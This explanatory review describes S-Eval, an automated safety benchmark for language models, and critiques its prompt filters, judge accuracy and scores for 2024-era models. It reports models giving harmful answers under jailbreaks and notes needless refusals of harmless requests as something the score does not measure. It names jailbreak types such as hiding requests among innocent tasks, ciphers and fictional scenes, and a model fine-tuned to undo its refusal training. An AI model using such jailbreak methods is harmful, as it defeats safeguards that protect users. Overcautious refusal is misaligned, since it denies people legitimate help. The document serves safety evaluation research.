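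The models' overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, although they kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original texts. They must also have switched many wrong answers to right ones, so the 75.7% figure overstates the damage. Some of the texts were evidently borderline, and the human annotators often disagreed about them before settling on a label.

Warning the models about disguised characters helped by only one or two points. Showing them an image of the text had a larger but mixed effect. When characters were built from foreign symbols, the models kept 80.7% of their correct decisions with images and 76.2% with plain text, though only ten of the 12 models could accept images. When characters were split, they kept 78.1% with images and 83.6% with plain text. TextShield's shape vectors also come from images, but each image shows a single character, so a character split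 in two becomes two separate images.

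## S-Eval: automated safety testing of large language models

S-Eval uses one language model to write risky questions and another to judge the tested model's answers. In 2024 Yuan and colleagues used it to test 21 models. When they tried ten jailbreaks on each question, even the most resistant model gave at least one harmful answer to 76% of the questions.

### From a list of risks to 220,000 prompts

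The team first drew on government policies and companies' content rules to define eight dimensions of risk: crime, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, and unsound advice on medicine, law or finance. These divide into 102 specific risks over up to four levels. For example, crime includes property infringement, which includes fraud.

Ordinary chatbots are poor at writing risky questions because their developers have trained them to refuse. When the team asked GPT-4 for prompts about crime, it refused 80% of the requests. The team therefore fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen-14B-Chat, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, on examples that undid its training to refuse. The resulting model can write test prompts from the definition of a risk, from facts the team gathered online, or from an existing prompt, which it rewrites to make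 the harmful purpose less obvious.

Two filters then remove weak prompts. The first compares pairs of prompts within the same risk subcategory:

S(p₁, p₂) = 0.2 × S_sem(p₁, p₂) + 0.8 × S_lev(p₁, p₂)

S_sem is the cosine similarity of the prompts' vectors, which TextBugger used for whole documents. S_lev compares the wording, using the number of single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into the other. A pair counts as near-duplicates if S exceeds 0.55. Because wording has four times the weight of meaning, the filter can miss paraphrases. For example, two prompts that score 0.95 for meaning and 0.40 for wording have an S of 0.51, so both stay. The benchmark may therefore contain fewer distinct questions than its size suggests.

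The second filter is meant to remove harmless prompts. It sends each prompt to several sample models, and a judge gives each answer a safety confidence between 0 and 1. The filter keeps the prompt only if the average is below 0.95. One low score can be enough to keep a prompt. With five sample models, for example, four scores of 0.99 and one of 0.70 average 0.93.

S-Eval has 10,000 base risk prompts in Chinese and 10,000 in English. The test-generating model rewrote each one with ten jailbreaks, producing 200,000 attack prompts. Some jailbreaks exploit the conflict between being helpful and being harmless, for example by pressing the tested model to sound agreeable. Others use forms that safety training may not have covered, such as ciphers. The ten also include fictional scenes, misleading instructions and harmful requests hidden among harmless tasks.

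Yuan and colleagues describe the whole process as requiring "no human involvement", and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also credits S-Eval with eliminating human annotation. This is true of running the test, but building it took a lot of human work. Experienced content reviewers wrote or rewrote prompts for the training data, and specialists corrected the labels used to train the judge.

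### The judge model's mistakes

The judge model is also a fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat. Its training data was 100,000 question-answer pairs, with ten models each answering 10,000 risky questions. GPT-4 labelled each answer and explained the label, and the specialists corrected its mistakes. For each new answer, the judge returns a label, a score and a short explanation.

The team tested the judge on 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 English answers that people had labelled. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful answers a judge flags and the share of safe answers it passes. The judge reached 92.23% in Chinese and 88.23% in English, against 78.00% and 72.36% for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was usually right when it flagged an answer, but it flagged only 58% of the harmful Chinese answers and 48% of the English ones.

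Some of that gap may exist because the judge had learned the team's definitions of harm and GPT-4-Turbo had not. A bigger limitation is that all 2,000 answers came from one small model, Qwen-7B-Chat, so the test doesn't establish how well the judge handles the longer or more carefully hedged answers of other models.

If the error rates do carry over, they allow a rough correction of the scores. In English, the judge flagged 84.13% of harmful answers, and its balanced accuracy implies that it also flagged 7.7% of safe ones. For Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, the measured rate of harmful answers was 14.9%, which would correspond to a true rate of about 9.5%. For Mistral-7B, the measured 65.8% would correspond to about 76%. The judge would thus understate the differences between models without changing their order.

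Alibaba develops the Qwen models, so the ranking is worth checking against an outside judge. Across 12 models, the S-Eval judge's English scores correlated at 0.92 with those of Meta's LLaMA-Guard-2, which is fairly reassuring. The team also reports that at least three of four evaluation methods agreed on 88.5% of Chinese answers and 83.7% of English ones. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because at least three methods would agree on 62.5% of answers if each labelled them safe or unsafe by coin toss.

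### Scores of models from 2024

S-Eval reports two main numbers. With J as the judge's verdict (1 for safe, 0 for harmful), they are:

Safety score = (sum of J over base risk prompts) / (number of base risk prompts)

Attack success rate = (sum of 1 − J over attack prompts) / (number of attack prompts)

For attack prompts, the judge reads the model's answer alongside the original base risk prompt, because the disguised version might confuse it.

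The experiments used a sample of 1,000 base risk prompts in each language and the 20,000 attack prompts made from them. The table gives selected results for models from 2024 and earlier, all of which newer versions have replaced. "Closed" models were available only as online services, while anyone could download the "open" ones.

| Model | Access | Safety score, Chinese | Safety score, English | Attack success, English | At least one of ten attacks works, English |
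|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErnieBot-4.0 (Baidu) | Closed | 79.7% | 87.6% | 46.4% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Open | Not tested | 85.1% | 34.4% | 97.0% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | Open | 73.1% | 71.5% | 48.2% | 99.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Open | Not tested | 69.1% | 16.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Closed | 57.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 54.0% | 52.0% | 33.2% | 95.9% |
| Gemini-1.0-Pro | Closed | 53.9% | 41.9% | 58.8% | 99.5% |
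| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Open | Not tested | 34.2% | 63.8% | 99.9% |

(The paper's text gives 21.77% as the attack success rate for LLaMA-3-8B, but its table and the ten individual results give 16.90%. The higher figure belongs to LLaMA-2-70B.)

In English, GPT-4-Turbo gave harmful answers to 40.0% of the plain prompts and only 32.8% of the attack prompts, but 91.1% of the questions drew a harmful answer under at least one attack. The 32.8% is an average over ten attacks with very different success rates. Hiding the request among innocent tasks worked 73.9% of the time, while a scripted dialogue worked 1.1%. Seven of the ten attacks did no better than asking plainly, perhaps because the disguise looked suspicious or garbled the request.

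The 91.1% is the share of questions on which at least one of the ten attacks produced a harmful answer. Ten attacks on 1,000 questions produced 3,280 harmful answers, spread over 911 questions, or about 3.6 each. If the attacks had worked independently, they would have succeeded at least once on 99.2% of questions, so there must be some questions on which most of the attacks failed. The paper calls this an adaptive attack, but the program tries all ten attacks on every question, whereas TextShield's adaptive attack chose each edit by querying the system.

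This measure is also the most sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because a single false alarm among the ten answers counts as a successful attack. If the judge wrongly flagged 7.7% of safe answers and its errors were independent, a model that always answered safely would still fail on 55% of the questions. False alarms can't account for most of GPT-4-Turbo's 91.1%, since one attack alone reached 73.9%. But they make the near-100% figures in the last column hard to interpret, especially because the team did not test the judge separately on answers to jailbreaks.

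The responses that the judge counts as harmful also vary in seriousness. An overconfident answer about an investment lowers the safety score as much as instructions for making a weapon do. GPT-4o's lowest score in Chinese, 23.3%, was for inappropriate suggestions, the dimension that covers medical, legal and financial advice.

### Language, size and randomness

To compare languages, the team machine-translated the English prompts, then translated the answers back into English for judging. Some models did much worse outside their main languages. Baichuan2-13B scored 77.4% in English but 33.9% in Korean, and ChatGLM3-6B scored 59.7% in Chinese but 29.2% in French.

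Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are less safe in languages with less training text. The results for the two GPT-4 models fit this only loosely. Their average score was 56.0% in English and 46.2% in Swahili, but it was lower in French (51.5%) than in Bengali (53.0%), although far more text is available in French. ChatGLM3-6B also scored highest in Korean because it often gave irrelevant or repetitive answers, which the judge counted as safe.

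Safety scores in English rose with model size, then fell for the largest model in each family. LLaMA-2 dropped from 85.1% at 13 billion parameters to 77.2% at 70 billion, too large a drop to be sampling error. Qwen dropped only two points, about what chance could produce with 1,000 prompts. In Chinese, the largest Qwen model was the safest of the three sizes tested, at 73.1% against 66.5% for the 14-billion version. The evidence for a size threshold beyond which safety stops improving therefore comes mainly from the English results.

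More capable models were more vulnerable to attacks that used encrypted prompts. In English, these attacks worked 0.1% of the time on Qwen-14B and 12.8% of the time on GPT-4-Turbo. A model has to decode a request before it can answer it, so weaker models probably resisted some of these attacks only because they couldn't decode the prompts.

The last experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. Safety scores fell as temperature rose. But the team used only prompts that the model had answered safely with no randomness, so the starting score was 100% and could only fall. The experiment left out prompts that had drawn harmful answers, which might have drawn safe ones at a higher temperature. The results show that a model may give a harmful answer to a prompt it once answered safely, but not that randomness makes models less safe overall.

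### Harder prompts, refusals and closed models

Yuan and colleagues argue that S-Eval reveals risks better than earlier benchmarks because models score lower on it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 97.5% in English on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 60.0% on S-Eval. But S-Eval kept only prompts that the sample models had some difficulty answering safely, so the lower scores are partly a result of how the prompts were selected. If the same judge did the filtering, it would also have kept some harmless prompts whose answers it tended to flag by mistake. Yuan and colleagues also claim that every model scored lower on S-Eval than on all four comparison benchmarks, but in their own table LLaMA-2-13B scored slightly higher in English on S-Eval (85.1%) than on Flames (84.6%).

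A smaller experiment provides better evidence for the prompts. Three models wrote prompts about crime, which all went through the same filters. Five test models averaged 63.1% on the fine-tuned model's prompts, 71.9% on those of the original Qwen-14B-Chat and 75.1% on GPT-4's. The fine-tuned model produced a usable prompt for 82.8% of requests, compared with 19.0% for the original and 12.3% for GPT-4. S-Eval is also useful for comparing models because their scores vary widely, from 34.2% to 87.6% in English.

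A more basic problem is that a model could score 100% by refusing everything, because S-Eval's safety score counts harmful answers but not needless refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines both, since stronger safety training can increase refusals of harmless requests. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4-Turbo on S-Eval, which Yuan and colleagues link to fewer refusals of harmful prompts, but the score does not measure whether GPT-4o also refused fewer harmless ones.

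The paper also concludes that closed models are safer overall than open ones. But in English the four closed models averaged 60.4%, below the 62.0% average of the 13 open ones, and in Chinese they led by only about one point. The closed models resisted attacks better in Chinese, but in English the open LLaMA-3-8B resisted them better than any closed model. Later results on a different test are also mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists the closed GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at the top, with 0.93 and 0.90 out of 1, but puts the open Qwen3 (0.79) above the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74) and Grok-4 (0.40).

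### Octopus, YuFeng-XGuard and later versions

The team presented S-Eval at ISSTA (2025), a software testing conference, and updated the project that October. IS2Lab, the Zhejiang University lab behind the project, runs the *S-Eval Leaderboard* (2024), which lists a score of 91.2% for an open reasoning model in an entry dated August 2025. That is higher than any 2024 model's score in the paper, although a change of judge may account for some of the difference. The leaderboard's attack results date from May 2024.

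As a safety precaution, Yuan and colleagues included only a few high-risk prompts in the public data, mixed with low-risk ones. Rerunning the test on this data may therefore give different scores from those in the paper.

The October update came with a new judge, Alibaba-AAIG's *Octopus*, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its developers compared it with other judges by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct.

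| Judge | S-Eval | Aegis | WildGuard | BeaverTails | Average of all four | Average without S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | 90.3 | 81.1 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 |
| MD-Judge-v0.2 | 69.2 | 81.6 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 84.8 |
| WildGuard | 41.2 | 83.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 72.9 | 83.4 |

Octopus has the best average only because of its large lead on S-Eval, the source of all its training data. It comes a close third on the other three datasets, though MD-Judge had trained on part of one of them, BeaverTails. Octopus is a sensible choice for scoring S-Eval, but the table gives little reason to prefer it elsewhere.

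S-Eval also supplied the risk categories and much of the training data for the guardrail model *YuFeng-XGuard*. The categories now fall under nine dimensions, including one for risks to minors. The model outputs the risk category first, so a service can block a message immediately and request an explanation only when needed. Operators can add or narrow categories in plain language without retraining the model.

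The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard had the highest average F1 on both prompts and responses. With S-Eval excluded from the average, it still leads on prompts, but its response score falls to 84.9, behind the 85.9 of Qwen3Guard, another Alibaba guardrail, in its looser setting. The tests also use S-Eval's successor, SEval2.0, to check whether guardrails needlessly block constructive answers, which the original safety score does not measure. On SEval2.0 responses, the larger YuFeng-XGuard scored 80.8, against 66.3 for the same-size Qwen3Guard in its strict setting.

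An extended version of the S-Eval paper, for the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, covers 29 models. It adds a defense that applies different safety rules to different risks, and it examines how reasoning affects safety. The conference paper said that an unnamed "industrial partner" had used S-Eval to test models serving millions of users, and the extended version identifies that partner as Alibaba.

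Other researchers have also used S-Eval. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before answering, takes its unsafe prompts from S-Eval and adds safe ones from real conversations.

### Chinese benchmarks and official requirements

Chinese safety benchmarks differ mainly in how they ask questions and who writes them. *SafetyBench*, by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions. *Flames* has 2,251 open questions that people wrote to be difficult. *JailBench* (2025) is closer to S-Eval because it also uses language models to expand its prompts and adds jailbreaks, but it bases its risk categories on Chinese language and culture. S-Eval uses the same categories in both of its languages, which makes comparisons between them easier but may miss risks specific to China.

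China's official requirements cover some of the same risks. TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in 2024, lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, whereas the closest heading in S-Eval is political extremism. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model may also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it should answer.
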